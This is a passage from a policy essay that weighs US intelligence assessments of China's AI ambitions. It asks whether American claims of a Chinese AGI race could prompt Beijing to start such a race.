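In their 2025 Annual Threat Assessment, the US intelligence agencies described a "multifaceted, national-level strategy" to make China the "most influential AI power by 2030", as quoted in Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). In the 2026 edition, the agencies wrote that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030" and called it "the most capable competitor" in AI (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026).

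Both statements are about intent and match the date in China's 2017 plan. The 2026 text treats the United States as the current leader and says China is "driving AI adoption at scale" with its large pool of talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships. Its section on AI doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. On the public evidence, the agencies see a Chinese bid for general leadership in AI, much as Sheehan and Chan do. They have not publicly endorsed Helberg's claim that China is racing towards AGI.

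The assessment is a summary for Congress and the public. Its few sentences on Chinese AI give no estimate of the gap between the two countries' models, no level of confidence and no dissents. Defense One noted that the assessment also left out election interference and disinformation, which earlier hearings had covered at length and which the Trump administration had stopped trying to prevent. That omission might reflect pressure or a sincere change of priorities. Either way, the absence of AGI from a public summary is only modest evidence about what the classified assessments contain.

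Some public critics found the 2026 assessment too calm. Montgomery and Yang (2026) argued in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* that it understated cyberattacks and China's strategy towards Taiwan, but they approved of its treatment of AI.

The clearest support for Lovely's charge that officials bury contrary intelligence would be a sceptical official assessment of Chinese AI that they received and ignored. The public record is too thin to show whether one exists. Intelligence officials who looked into Altman's claim about a Chinese AGI project found no evidence for it, but the government didn't fund his plan, so nobody seems to have overruled them. The best-documented reassuring assessments are CAISI's, which the government published. According to Axios, policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

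The absence of known cases doesn't show that officials made the race claim in good faith. The Army and Navy's dissents on Soviet missiles stayed secret for decades, and any comparable dispute about Chinese AI would probably still be classified. An estimate from 2017 or 2024 may one day show that officials knew the claim was weak, or that they had better evidence for it than the public did.

### Could a false claim come true?

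A false claim that China is racing to AGI could become true if Chinese leaders believed that the United States was racing. American officials might say that China is racing and that the winner will dominate the loser, then fund a programme or restrict China's access to chips. Chinese leaders could conclude that the United States expects AGI to be decisive and intends to get it first, and start a programme of their own. American officials would then cite that programme as proof that their claim was right.

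Kuiken made the precautionary argument that even a tiny chance of losing the race justifies an American programme, and Chinese leaders could use the same argument to justify theirs. An American law ordering a "Manhattan Project" for AGI could easily persuade them that the chance was real, even if they had thought the idea was science fiction.

The U.S. Intelligence Community accepts parts of this reasoning. In its 2026 assessment, it says that America's lead in AI "is driving other global powers to build competitive AI ecosystems of their own." It also expects improvements in American satellites to create a "security dilemma", in which one side's defences frighten the other into developing new weapons. But fear doesn't always lead to arming. The Intelligence Community also says that Chinese officials probably fear Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, and that this fear is likely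 driving them to focus on arms control talks.

Some historical evidence suggests that American advances affect Chinese AI policy. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat one of the world's best Go players. Later that year the Obama administration published its first AI strategy documents. Chinese researchers who advised the government said afterwards that both the match and the documents had influenced the 2017 plan. If they are right, China was responding to American progress and planning, and might have done so even if no American had ever mentioned a race with China.

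Chips provide better evidence. After the 2022 controls, Chinese developers had a much stronger reason to buy domestic processors, and Meituan's model suggests that some now can. Huawei and others might have made that progress anyway, because China had been spending heavily on chip self-sufficiency since 2014. The controls probably sped up an existing effort.

The evidence that American announcements have provoked China into racing for AGI is weak so far. The China commission called for an American Manhattan Project in November 2024, and in January 2025 OpenAI, alongside President Trump, announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres. The plans that Chinese leaders issued in August and October 2025 were an obvious place to respond, but they focused on factories, public services and robots. Chinese leaders may have responded in secret, or they may not have felt provoked, because Congress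 never funded the Manhattan Project and Trump went on to allow chip sales to China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes a similar point about those sales, which suggest that Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either.

Chinese companies have become more ambitious over the same period, and American talk may have contributed. Alibaba adopted superintelligence as a goal after OpenAI and Meta did. But companies also imitate successful competitors for commercial reasons, and Liang was aiming at AGI before the commission mentioned it.

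If China starts a state programme, its timing will help show whether Americans provoked it. A programme that began before 2024 would suggest that Helberg was right about intent when he spoke. One that began after a large American programme would fit the self-fulfilling account better, though China might have wanted AGI anyway. Analysts could look for signs other than speeches, such as leading companies no longer releasing their models, the state taking chips from several companies and giving them to one, or prominent researchers no longer publishing. Each of these could also happen without a state programme. Moonshot might close its models to make money, for example, and the House committee already reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.
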